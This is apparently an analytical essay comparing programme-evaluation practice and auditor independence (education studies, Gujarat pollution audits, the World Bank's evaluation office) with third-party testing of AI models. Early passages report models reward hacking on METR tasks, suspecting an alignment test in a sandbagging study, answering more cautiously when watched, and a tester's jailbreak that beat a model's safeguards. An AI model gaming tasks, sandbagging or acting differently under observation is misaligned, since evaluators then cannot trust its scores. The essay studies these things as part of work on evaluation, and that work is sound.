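| Professional practice | Disclosing past work for the publisher, and getting help with unfamiliar statistics | Disclosing a past job at the developer, and getting help from a virologist |
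| Methodology | Choosing comparison schools and interpreting scores | Drawing out the model's full ability, and checking whether it cheated or recognised the test |
| Context | Finding out why some teachers dislike the programme | Finding out who will use the model, with which safeguards, and what decision depends on the test |
| Planning and management | Finishing classroom visits before the end of term | Fitting the test into the pre-deployment window and the computing budget |
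| Interpersonal skills | Negotiating access with head teachers, and telling an official that scores barely rose | Negotiating access and publication with the developer, and telling its engineers that a safeguard failed |

Four of the domains carry over to model testing with little change. An evaluator who has negotiated with a difficult school district knows to settle publication rights early, and one who reflects honestly on her own limits will do the same when she tests a model. The methodology domain needs a great deal of new content, much of which appears in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). OpenAI is describing how its own products should be tested, but most of its advice would make the tests stricter.

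Elicitation is the testers' term for drawing out a model's full ability. On a long task, a model works within a harness, the software that gives it tools, keeps track of what it has done and lets it retry failed steps. A model may complete a task in a good harness but never in a simpler one. The computing budget matters too. When UK AISI raised the budget in a test on simulated computer networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the end. A tester who had stopped at 10 million would have underestimated what a patient attacker could do. OpenAI recommends that testers call the score a lower bound in such cases, which is the evaluator's old duty to report limitations, but a tester can do this only if she knows about the limitation.

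Models can also score too high through reward hacking, which means exploiting a shortcut in the task or scoring instead of doing the intended work. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. People then reviewed the successful attempts and found reward hacking in some of them. Without those attempts, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A tester who couldn't do this review would have to publish the inflated figure or rely on the developer to say which successes to discount.

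The hardest new skill is recognising when a model behaves differently because it is under test. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to sandbag, or underperform on purpose, by leading it to believe that high scores might block its release or cause its developer to remove some of its abilities. The model still answered almost everything correctly. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. So the model may have no inclination to sandbag, or it may have behaved well because it suspected a test. A tester who saw only the answers would have been more reassured than the evidence justified.

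OpenAI gives testers guidance on elicitation and asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex, its coding agent. This is sensible because OpenAI knows its models better than any outsider, but testers who can only follow the guidance will mostly find what OpenAI already knows how to look for. UK AISI's testers could do more than follow it. They used Codex to build a custom harness for attacking GPT-5.5's safeguards and found a single method that got the model to produce forbidden hacking content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied.

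### The objection that there is nothing settled to be competent in

A competency framework assumes that a field has reliable methods for its members to learn. Cotra gives a reason to think that AI testing lacks them. Companies report how their models score on tests of alignment, but it is hard, even for a qualified tester, to tell whether training has made the models safer or only taught them to do well on those tests.

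Krywko, reporting for Scientific American, found no standard for a rigorous audit, and the experts he interviewed disagreed about a basic question of method. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not think anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this won't help anyone anticipate new problems. His group gave models the same tasks while varying who they believed they were talking to. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the person appeared to work at an AI laboratory, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, and Steinhardt says the field does not really know how to solve this. Huo (2026), reporting for NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also notes that there are many questions about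 the state of the science.

More access will not supply the missing methods, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. Time may not supply them either. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) found no agreed terminology or set of methods for evaluating the large general-purpose models then available. Developers have since moved on to agents, which act on their own over long periods. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (2026), Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues consider many existing practices ill-suited to agents. In November 2026 METR reported that models' abilities in AI research were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure.

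One reply is that programme evaluation became a profession, and agreed on rules of conduct, well before it had settled its methods. In 1994 the evaluator Blaine Worthen listed nine marks of a mature profession and found that evaluation had six. It lacked certification, a way to exclude unqualified people, and influence over training. The AEA published its principles that year anyway. The Canadian society adopted ethical guidelines in 1995, competencies in 2008 and a credential in 2010, but did not adopt a definition of evaluation until 2014. Scriven and Fetterman disagreed about whether a programme's own staff should judge it. Rules about disclosing conflicts and admitting limitations are most useful when the methods are weak.

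This reply is good on conduct but less convincing on technique. Evaluators of reading programmes mostly argued over which of several workable methods to prefer, any of which could show whether the children could read. It isn't clear that any available method can show whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A credential for model testers could reasonably cover elicitation, checks for reward hacking and honest reporting. It could not show that the holder can certify a model as safe, though some readers would assume that it did.

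Cotra wants outside investigators to show their competence by publishing as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that other scientists can judge the work for themselves. This would make it harder for developers to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. It seems better than a credential for a young field, because scientists would assess the report itself rather than the author's description of her own experience. But developers may redact the evidence that outside scientists most need, as Anthropic did with METR's October assessment.

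### Expertise and distance

Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. Few outsiders have done those jobs. According to an article in Fortune (2026), most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models, so testers often recruit from there. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had spent three years at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a widely used method of training models on human feedback, also worked at OpenAI before he joined the US government's AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI. Miles Brundage led OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams. In January 2026 he launched AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026).

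Testers who used to work for a developer know where its records are likely to be incomplete and which reassurances to distrust. They may also have friends there, own stock in the company, or hold the same assumptions as the people they are judging. But a past job does not show whether someone favors or opposes the developer. Barnes told TIME that she had been one of the most openly critical employees at OpenAI.

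A future job may be the more serious problem. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes a hypothetical evaluator whose sister works at the developer he is testing. During the evaluation she offers him a job there at four times his salary, plus equity, and he decides to be lenient. Bak-Coleman objects that the employment check in AEF-1, a set of independence rules from a group of testing organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, misses pending offers, recent jobs and past consulting. The development banks' rules would have disqualified this evaluator as soon as he began seeking the job.

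A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* thinks that critics make too much of these ties. The commenter compares testers to financial regulators, who also move between government and the industry they oversee because few other people understand it, and would rather criticise particular decisions than infer bad behaviour from someone's associations. An old job at OpenAI is poor evidence that a report is biased. But outsiders rarely see the decisions, such as which findings a tester softened or which redactions it chose not to contest. Conflict-of-interest rules are therefore based on ties, which are easier to observe.

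Even evaluators who have never been employed by a developer can lose their detachment once they work alongside its staff. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and come to think of them as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that placing auditors alongside employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." METR and Accenture now work inside Anthropic, and some METR staff already had social ties to people there.

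Testers would do well to treat their staff's past and future jobs differently. A tester that turned away everyone who had worked for a developer would lose people it can't easily replace. Instead, it could disclose their past jobs and keep them from judging their own work, as the UN group's rule requires. Future jobs are easier to restrict. A developer could promise not to recruit anyone who is evaluating it or has done so in the past year, and the tester would lose no expertise it already had. But the tester might find hiring harder, since some candidates would hesitate to take a job that closed off a much better-paid one.

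## What happens to findings when the evaluated party pays

People who write conflict-of-interest rules assume that evaluators tend to go easy on clients they depend on. This is plausible, but the effect could be too small to be worth preventing. Researchers have tried to measure it by comparing the results a programme's maker gets with those outsiders get, and by asking evaluators anonymously what their clients wanted changed. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers also changed who chose and paid the auditors of several hundred factories.

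### The developer effect

In this research, a developer is the maker of the programme being evaluated, such as the publisher of a reading course. Publishers have a commercial reason to want good results. According to The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*, low-achieving schools in the United States that want federal improvement money must choose programmes that have shown positive effects in rigorous tests.

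In *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) tested whether developers' studies are as trustworthy as independent ones by comparing average effect sizes in the What Works Clearinghouse, an archive of education research set up by the US Department of Education. An effect size here is the difference in scores between pupils who had the programme and pupils who did not, measured in standard deviations. Evaluations that developers ran or commissioned had substantially larger effect sizes than independent ones, a pattern known as the developer effect.

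A 2019 working version of the paper covered roughly 170 studies of reading and mathematics programmes, the oldest from 1984. The Hechinger Report put the difference between developers' and independent studies at 70%. In an invented example, independent studies find that a reading programme produces a gain of 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 54th percentile. The developer's study, with a gain 70% larger, would put the same pupil at about the 57th. A district that relied on the developer's study would overestimate the programme's benefit, though the programme would still do some good.

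This gap can arise without anyone falsifying data. Rebecca Wolf, the lead author, told The Hechinger Report that a company is unlikely to publish unfavourable results, and speculated that it may label a failed trial a "pilot" and file it away. If a publisher runs four honest trials of a useless programme and releases only the one that came out well by luck, a reader who checks that trial will find nothing wrong with it. Kappan, an education magazine, mentions two other possible causes from the same research: leaving out pupils who are unlikely to benefit, and writing one's own test.

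The website EdCentral summarises a separate review of 373 studies from the same archive, with 1,553 effect sizes, which grouped tests by who had written them. Average effects were larger on tests written by people with a possible stake in the programme, even after the reviewers allowed for study quality and programme type. People with a stake may still write such tests in good faith. If a publisher tests pupils on the words its lessons taught, they will do well even if they have not become better at reading anything else.

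Criminologists found a starker contrast between developers, who reported large effects on reoffending when they tested their own crime-reduction programmes, and independent evaluators, who found none in replications. Eisner (2009), in *No Effects in Independent Prevention Trials*, considered how to find out why. One explanation, which he called the cynical view, is that the developers' results are biased, either because the developers have money and reputations at stake or because they sincerely believe in the programme and resolve every doubtful choice in its favour.

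The high-fidelity view, which is more charitable, is that developers may deliver their programmes better than anyone else. They train the staff themselves and correct a bad session the same week, while the staff in an independent trial may be overworked and have skipped half the manual. Both sets of results could then be accurate, because the developer's trial would show what the programme can do and the independent trial would show what it does in ordinary use.

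Developers would report larger effects than independent evaluators whether the cause was better delivery or bias, so the size of the gap doesn't show which explanation is right. If better delivery explains the gap, it should shrink when researchers compare trials in which outsiders rated the delivery equally good. If bias explains it, the gap should be widest where developers had the most freedom to choose tests and decide what to publish. The evidence on tests that developers made themselves fits the bias explanation somewhat better, though the effect of a well-taught lesson would also show up most clearly on a test that closely matched it.

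Wolf and colleagues also found evidence against the idea that developers simply evaluate more effective programmes. That evidence is weaker against the high-fidelity view, because even an average programme could do unusually well while its developer is supervising.

Eisner's critics objected that he was looking for bias in only one direction. They argued that a scrupulous developer might try especially hard to find harm in her own programme, and that an independent evaluator might be hoping to "get a scalp". They described one case in which the independent evaluations were more favourable. One case does little to offset an average over many studies, but the critics were right that an evaluator with no financial stake can still want a particular answer. The evidence on missing trials is also mixed. Criminologists later pooled 42 studies to measure evaluators' influence and found no significant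 sign that unfavourable results had gone unpublished, although a test on so few studies could easily miss such a bias.

A school deciding what to buy won't have the publisher's best trainer next year, so the developer's figure is probably too high for that school, whichever side of the dispute is right.

### Who leans on evaluators, and when

Researchers have asked evaluators how findings change between the data and the published report, because comparisons of effect sizes reveal little about this. For *You Want Me to Do WHAT?*, Morris and Clark (2013) sent an anonymous survey to a random sample of more than 2,500 members of the American Evaluation Association. Of those who replied, 42% said they had faced pressure from a key stakeholder to misrepresent findings, and 70% of this group had faced it more than once. The stakeholder usually wanted the results to look more positive, or less negative,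 than the evaluator thought right.

In nearly 40% of episodes, the evaluator believed that the person applying the pressure knew they were asking for misrepresentation. In the rest, the evaluator may have attributed the pressure to enthusiasm or honest disagreement. Respondents thought that the pressure had led to actual misrepresentation in 16% of episodes, and they were least satisfied when someone changed a report without their consent. Morris and Clark find the 16% somewhat reassuring, but people tend to judge their own conduct generously, and the survey would not have counted an evaluator who softened a finding before anyone asked.

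Only 37% of the sample replied, and evaluators with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. Even if none of the non-respondents had ever faced pressure, the true figure for the sample would be about 16% (42% of 37%), or more than one evaluator in seven. If all of them had, it would be about 79%. Neither extreme is likely.

Pleger, Sager and colleagues (2017), in *Are Some Countries More Prone to Pressure Evaluators than Others?*, compared surveys from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. In all four, evaluators named the person who commissioned the evaluation as the main source of influence. Social Science Space's *Prone to Pressure* (2016), a summary by two of the researchers, describes requests ranging from changing the wording to misinterpreting results. Among evaluators who had felt pressure, 49% in Germany and 90% in Switzerland had felt it more than once. German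 evaluators seemed more exposed to pressure overall but no more inclined to give in. The differences between countries call for some caution because they come from separate surveys.

In the Swiss survey, Pleger and Sager (2016, *Don't tell me cause it hurts*) also found that pressure was more common in summative evaluations, which judge results, than in formative ones, which help people improve a programme while it is running. That makes sense, because a client can act on advice privately but has to live with a judgement of its results. A published safety test of a new AI model is much closer to a summative evaluation.

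The most detailed evidence about timing is British, and comes from 204 academics who had worked on research commissioned by government departments, out of 357 whom the surveyors reached by email. About half said the department had asked for at least one change to their draft that would affect how readers interpreted the findings or how much weight they gave them. Of those asked, 20% made the changes, 74% compromised and 5% refused.

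One academic described an official who demanded a set of figures, against the researchers' advice, because he expected them to make the programme look good. When they did not, he wanted them taken out. The department's project team then emailed and telephoned four or five times a day until the figures were removed from the executive summary.

Yet these requests seem to have had little effect on the overall verdicts. Of the academics whose department asked for no changes, 46% produced a broadly supportive report, compared with 52% of those who compromised, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many respondents said they accepted changes to wording but not to substance.

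Reports differed much more according to who set the questions at the start of the work. When the department had a clear idea of the precise questions, 50% of reports supported the policy, compared with 23% when it left them to the researchers. One respondent recalled that officials would not allow a comparison with a realistic control group. Another said that officials had replaced the whole sample of case studies, which brought in more people who agreed with the policy. If the department removes an awkward question before the research begins, an academic can defend every sentence of the resulting report and still mislead its readers.

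The questions may not have caused all of the difference in these figures, because a department may be most ready to specify questions about programmes it already understands and has reason to think are working. The academics also classified their own reports, and they have an interest in appearing resistant to pressure. They had university salaries, and nobody from a commercial research company replied to the surveyors' early approaches, so the figures leave out the people who depended most on the next contract.

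Clients see some of this differently. Research in Switzerland found that they often did not realise evaluators felt pressured, and that evaluators rarely told them. Schmidli, Pleger and Hadorn (2022), in *Don't you forget about me*, later tried to survey American clients but got only 62 usable responses after emailing more than 55,000 addresses, so their percentages prove little. The paper is more useful for its distinction between constructive influence, such as correcting the evaluator's enrolment figures, and destructive influence, such as asking for an embarrassing result to be shortened. To tell the two apart, they consider whether the client is aware of what he is doing, whether the consequences would lower the evaluation's quality, and whether they would violate scientific standards.

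### Praise in United Nations reports

Surveys depend on memory and candour. Eckhard, Jankauskas and Leuschner examined the reports themselves in *Institutional design and biases in evaluation reports by international organizations*. They collected 1,082 evaluations published between 2012 and 2020 by nine organisations in the UN system, and used a language model to classify nearly a million sentences as positive, negative or neutral. The model was right about 89% of the time. They then calculated what share of the non-neutral sentences were positive.

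On average, 55% of the judgements in the executive summary were positive when the unit that ran an activity also commissioned its evaluation, compared with 46% when the organisation's central evaluation office commissioned it. Adjusting for differences between organisations and years hardly changed this gap of nine percentage points. The gap was about half as large in the main text, which is worrying because busy officials often read only the summary.

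Some of these activities may have received more praise because they went better, so the praise does not prove bias. Small projects, for example, are easier to complete than worldwide strategies. The gap in the summaries fell to about five points in a model that accounted for the type of activity and for features of the organisation, such as its size and general performance.

Eckhard and colleagues also found that reports were not clearly more or less positive when member states, rather than the organisation's own managers, controlled the evaluation system's budget, agenda and choice of head. This result doesn't support the development banks' rules, which put great weight on having the board control the budget and appoint the head of evaluation. But with only nine organisations, the study could easily have missed a real effect. The finding on commissioning is firmer because it draws on many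 reports of both kinds from the same organisations.

### The Gujarat experiment

None of these researchers could check an evaluator's report against the truth. That was possible in Gujarat, because anyone with the right equipment can measure a factory chimney's emissions again.

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the state have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures the pollution and sends the results to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. On paper, auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificate for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking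 all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned about half of these at random to the new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
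- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

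The other plants kept hiring their own auditors, as under the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges back-checked some of these plants without warning the auditors. For particulates, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, but 59% of the back-check readings were above it. Auditors reported 73% of readings in a narrow band just under the limit, where only 19% of the back-check readings fell. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

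The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants where a third party had assigned and paid them, so the improvement didn't come just from recruiting more honest auditors. But auditors in the new system still reported 39% of particulate readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

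Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it was at the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Truthful audits gave only the dirtiest plants a strong reason to cut pollution, because the regulator rarely imposed serious penalties for small violations. It issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300 per plant, against costs of $1,300.

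The experiment can't show how much of the 80% drop in false reporting came from central payment. Every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, because the sample was too small to test each part alone. Reported pollution in the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, just as accuracy pay began, while reports from the other plants stayed flat. This suggests that accuracy pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so some other change that affected only these plants could have caused the jump.

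Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on each other. Without back-checks, auditors could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing numbers. A reputation for leniency would still have brought in clients if auditors had not been randomly assigned. They also warn that two years is a short time and that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

### How future contracts can outweigh a fee

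A client can encourage a favourable result without making payment depend on one. In the invented contract between the developer Halden and the tester Tern, Halden pays $400,000 whatever Tern finds. If Tern discovers that an important safeguard fails, it can report this on the first page or bury it in an appendix. The fee is the same either way, so Tern would have no financial reason to bury the failure if Halden could never offer it another job.

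Now suppose that Halden plans four more models and might hire Tern for each. After a soft report the chance of being hired for the next one is 90%, and after a candid report it is 50%. Every later renewal has a 90% chance, and once Halden drops Tern it never comes back. All of these figures are invented. The expected number of future contracts is then:

- after a soft report, 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴, or about 3.10
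- after a candid report, 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³), or about 1.72

By reporting candidly, Tern would lose about 1.38 contracts, worth $550,000 in expected income, which is more than the whole fee for the current job. It would also avoid the cost of doing that work, but a small organisation with salaries to pay can't cut its costs that quickly. Halden has made no threat, and it can truthfully tell the public that payment never depends on the results.

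The same example shows why the Gujarat reforms might have worked better together. Suppose a second tester repeats one in five of Tern's tests, always notices if Tern has hidden something, and then ends Tern's work with Halden. Suppose also that an outside body assigns testers, and that each tester has a 90% chance of renewal whatever its last report said.

| Arrangement | Future contracts after a soft report | After a candid report | Expected gain from softening |
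|---|---|---|---|
| Halden chooses, no checks | 3.10 | 1.72 | $550,000 |
| Halden chooses, one test in five checked | 2.48 | 1.72 | $303,000 |
| Outside body assigns, no checks | 3.10 | 3.10 | nothing |
| Outside body assigns, one test in five checked | 2.48 | 3.10 | a loss of $248,000 |

With checks alone, Tern still profits from softening its findings here, unless exposure would also cost it more than about $1.5 million in work or donations from elsewhere. It might, if Tern's main asset is its reputation. Assignment alone removes Tern's reason to please Halden but gives it no reason to work hard. Candour is profitable for Tern only when checks and assignment are combined.

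Some evidence for this mechanism comes from finance. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia's comparison of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The agencies' ratings differed more when the agency that companies paid plausibly had more of the companies' business at stake.

### From schools and factories to AI models

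The prospect of future work probably influences model testers in nearly the same way as it influences evaluators. This applies even to testers such as METR that take no fees, because they still need access to the developer's unreleased models. They would weigh future access the way a paid evaluator weighs future fees.

The British finding about who sets the questions is also highly relevant to AI testing, though the percentages may differ. A developer that wants a reassuring report has little need to argue over the draft if it has already chosen the tasks, the model version and the number of days for testing. Testers with limited bargaining power might therefore do better to negotiate over scope than wording. They could also record every change the developer requests and the reason it gives, which would help outsiders tell corrected errors from softened findings, even if some entries had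 to stay vague for security reasons.

On tests of useful abilities, such as mathematics or coding, the developer effect should look much as it does in education. An AI company, like the publisher of a reading course, wants a high score and knows best how to get one, which is one reason to ask who paid for a benchmark such as FrontierMath. So the company's own score will tend to be higher than an outsider's, and it will be hard to say how much of the difference is bias.

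When a model is tested for dangerous abilities, the company's engineers are best placed to draw out everything it can do, which should raise the measured danger, but the company would usually prefer a low figure. If outside testers find more danger than the company did, the company's greater skill can't explain the difference, and somebody should ask how hard the company tried. If the company finds more, the outsiders most likely had too little time, access or expertise. Comparing the two results could therefore reveal more than the same comparison does in education, provided both sides publish.

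I expect model testers to omit findings or phrase them gently long before they invent data, as the auditors in Gujarat did. Those auditors were selling a document that the law required, often for less than an honest audit would have cost, and the regulator hardly read it. Model testers mostly took up the work because they worry about AI, and other researchers examine what they publish. There are also very few of them, and Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in concentrated markets have more reputation to protect, though they add that recent American history suggests concentration is not enough without oversight.

 

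Random assignment would be harder to copy. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms worked in the sample, and any of them could measure the same pollutants by the same standard procedures. Model testers specialise, so if a developer needs a test of virology knowledge, an outside body might have only one or two qualified organisations to choose from, which leaves little to randomise. The outside body could still choose the tester and pay it from a common fund. The developer could then no longer respond to a harsh report by withholding the next contract, which is probably the most important safeguard.

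Back-checks are partly practical for AI models. A second tester, perhaps a government institute such as UK AISI, could rerun a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the model. But two honest testers with different harnesses or computing budgets can get very different scores, whereas two honest chemists sampling the same outlet should roughly agree. Paying testers for agreement, as Gujarat did in the second year, could therefore penalize a tester for looking harder. A safer check would be for the second tester to read the transcripts and judge whether the first report described them fairly.

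The fall in pollution is the result least likely to carry over to AI testing on its own. Gujarat's dirtiest plants reduced their pollution because the regulator received the audits and could cut off their electricity. Even an accurate report carries no such threat if it goes only to the developer's safety director.

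## The World Bank's evaluation office: independence inside the institution evaluated

The auditors in Gujarat were outsiders who depended on the plants that hired them. By contrast, the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group is probably the best-known attempt to put independent evaluators inside the institution they evaluate. Its evaluators are Bank employees with access to Bank files, but the managers they judge cannot dismiss the group's head, cut its budget or rewrite its reports.

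The office evaluates the World Bank, which lends to governments, and two sister institutions. The International Finance Corporation (IFC) invests in private companies, and the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA) insures investors against political risk. According to Policy Commons' *Independent Evaluation Group*, the office began in 1970 as a unit in the Bank's own budgeting department. It now reports to the Board of Executive Directors, which represents the Bank's member governments and has authority over its president. A Board committee oversees the office's work.

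### Who appoints, pays and decides

The Board selects the office's head, and only the Board can remove her. When the Independent Evaluation Group (2011) published a self-evaluation, the Bank had no policy on what would justify dismissing her. The head then served a five-year term that the Board could renew, so she had some reason not to annoy the directors towards the end of her first term. An outside panel's 2015 *IEG External Review Report* recommended limiting the head to one term. In 2018 the Board adopted a single six-year term, according to the Independent Review Panel's *External Review of the Independent Evaluation Group of the World Bank Group* (2022), which the Board commissioned. The head may not work for any part of the Bank Group afterwards.

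The institutions that the Independent Evaluation Group evaluates pay for its work. In its *FY27 Work Program and Budget and FY28-29 Indicative Plan*, the office asked for $50.0 million for the year to June 2027: $38.5 million from the World Bank, $10.6 million from IFC and $0.9 million from MIGA. The Board approves the budget and managers have no authority over it, though the 2011 self-evaluation noted that discussions with IFC and MIGA often felt as if managers were allocating the money. A board could also weaken an evaluator slowly by letting its share of the institution's budget shrink. The office's share of the World Bank Group's administrative budget fell from 1.01% in fiscal year 2018 to 0.91% in 2026, although the dollar amount has risen every year since 2023.

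The office consults the Board and managers about what to evaluate, then writes its own work programme for the Board to approve. In 2009 managers tried to remove one item, an evaluation of the Bank's "matrix" structure of country units, sector units and Bank-wide networks. Their lawyer argued that the office could evaluate the Bank's operations but not the organisation of its staff, which the Bank's founding articles left to the president. The Board's committee disagreed, and the office published the evaluation in 2012.

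The victory had limits, since managers responded to the evaluation by giving up written strategies for most sectors, which the office had not recommended. The Independent Review Panel found that this left later evaluators with less to hold the Bank to. The office also has no protection from the Board, which can protect it from managers. It had earlier proposed to review the Group's internal governance, but dropped the idea after several Board members and the managers objected.

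The office has unrestricted access to staff and records during an evaluation, and its head attends senior management meetings. It is under less time pressure than model testers because it evaluates most projects after they close. But the Board has recently asked for quick assessments of programmes that have barely started, such as the response to COVID-19. The 2022 panel could not determine whether the office had the staff and methods to do many of these with authority.

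### Who may edit and publish

The office decides how to handle managers' comments on a draft. Under the Independent Evaluation Group's *Access to Information Policy* (2011), the office publishes a report as the directors received it, except for corrections, clarifications and the removal of material from non-public Bank documents. It normally includes management's response and a summary of the directors' discussion. If those documents are late, the office must still publish the report within 20 working days of the discussion, so managers can't block it by not responding. AI developers could adopt this rule without revealing secrets.

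The exceptions are broad. The Board can withhold a report if it thinks publication would do more harm than good, and the office does not release information that could cause the Bank Group "reputational or commercial injury", which almost any harsh finding could do. The self-evaluation also mentions resistance to publishing awkward findings in a 2008 evaluation of the Bank's *Doing Business* indicators and a 2009 evaluation of its health work. Both were published and were among the office's most downloaded products in those years.

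### Making managers respond

At the World Bank, follow-up continues for several years after management responds in writing to an evaluation. The Bank's progress on 155 recommendations from the office's larger evaluations, tracked between 2003 and 2010, was rated "high" or "substantial" in 41% of cases after one year and 76% by the fourth. MIGA did much worse. In 2009, its progress was not rated above "medium" on any of its 16 recommendations.

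Such figures depend on who does the rating and what counts as progress. IFC and the office rated IFC's progress separately, which at least exposed disagreements. Devex's *World Bank failing to follow watchdog advice, says IEG report* covered a less flattering report in which the office said Bank managers were failing to implement its recommendations properly and ignoring some of them.

In 2020 the office agreed to make fewer recommendations, and managers became responsible for turning each one into specific actions. Managers now report their progress every year, and the office checks the report before the Board's committee discusses the report and the office's assessment of it. The 2022 panel called this a decisive improvement. It also warned that managers' reports could turn into long lists of new policies and initiatives that seldom documented what was still going wrong. If an evaluator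 finds that a safeguard fails, a manager can truthfully report a new training course and working group without having fixed the safeguard.

### Staff who come from the Bank and go back

The rules on later employment are much looser for ordinary evaluators than for the head. Many evaluators have left the office for other jobs in the Bank Group, and about half of the staff the office recruited between 2006 and 2011 came from the Bank Group. The current head, Sabine Bernabè, is a former Bank economist, according to the Independent Evaluation Group's profile of her. In 2007 the Wall Street Journal complained that the office's staff had "every incentive to kiss the hand that feeds them" and called for the office to be abolished.

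The office has rules against the most obvious conflicts of interest. Evaluators may not judge work they were responsible for, and they must step aside if they apply for a job in the unit they are evaluating. But one employee questioned how strictly the office applied these rules, citing a colleague who had worked on a subject at the Bank and then helped to evaluate it. The rule on job applications also doesn't cover an evaluator who hopes to apply next year, even though she already has a reason to be lenient with that unit.

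Barring everyone from returning would remove that reason, but it would presumably make it hard to recruit younger evaluators who know how a Bank loan works. In 2011 the office extended the ban to its deputy head and most of its directors, which no comparable development bank did, and acknowledged that this might limit the posts to people near the end of their careers.

The office's own directors decide evaluators' pay, and a panel within the office decides their promotions. A harsh report should therefore not harm an evaluator's career in the office, though it might hurt her chances of getting a job elsewhere in the Bank.

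### Whether the office is willing to disagree

In its self-evaluation, the office concluded that it met 23 of the 26 standards on independence set by the Evaluation Cooperation Group, whose four dimensions of independence it helped to develop. This was the office's own judgement, and it concerned rules. The office also surveyed people who dealt with it. About 75% of Board members rated its independence high or very high, compared with 52% of Bank Group staff and 51% of respondents from charities and other nonprofits. Only 29 Board members answered, and none of these groups could easily see what evaluators had left out.

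Project ratings are better evidence because they show how often the office contradicts the staff. When a World Bank project ends, the staff evaluate it themselves, and the office then reviews their report and gives its own rating. Anyone can download the office's ratings from the Independent Evaluation Group's *IEG Data*. If the office often marks projects down, it is evidently willing to disagree. A small gap between the two sets of ratings is harder to interpret, since the staff may have been honest, the office may have been lenient, or the staff may have learned which ratings the office will accept.

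There is some reason to suspect the last of these. The Independent Evaluation Group's *Evaluation Scope and Evidence Base*, on the Bank's self-evaluation systems, found that ratings and the office's checks encouraged staff to treat self-evaluation as a compliance task and to be less candid. A narrowing gap could then mean that staff were writing more defensible reports while the projects remained mediocre.

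Most of the office's checks are also desk reviews, so the evaluators rely heavily on what the staff wrote, whereas the back-checkers in Gujarat took their own measurements. The office used to evaluate some projects more fully, about a quarter of the total in 2011. That share had fallen to 14% by fiscal year 2022 and was 3% or less in each of the next three years. In 2026 the office replaced these fuller evaluations with studies of small groups of similar projects, which include fieldwork. It planned two such studies for that year, compared with about 300 desk reviews of World Bank projects.

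The office's dealings with IFC are the clearest evidence that it will criticise. Between fiscal years 2017 and 2021, it rated performance unsatisfactory in more than half of the IFC projects it evaluated. IFC objected that the office was sampling investments from five to seven years earlier, which often differed from its current ones. IFC had also adopted a new way of predicting an investment's impact that did not match the office's method. Senior managers on both sides tried for more than a year to settle the dispute, then gave up. IFC may have been right about the method, but an office that wanted to please its managers would probably have conceded sooner.

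Pressure can also come from the member governments on the Board. When China led the creation of a rival lender, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, the World Bank had a reason to keep the rival's founding members happy. After 2016, their World Bank projects received higher ratings than other countries' projects, and the office was less likely to mark them down. Their projects may have gone better, but if the Bank was rating them generously, the office's separation from management did not prevent it.

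### The complaint that independence gets in the way of learning

Board members value the office more than the people who run projects do. In the 2010 survey, 53% of Board members who answered said they used its work "very much" or "a great deal", compared with 20% of staff. In 2022 the outside panel reported that a clear and growing majority of staff did not find the office's results useful for designing projects, though few people had answered the latest survey.

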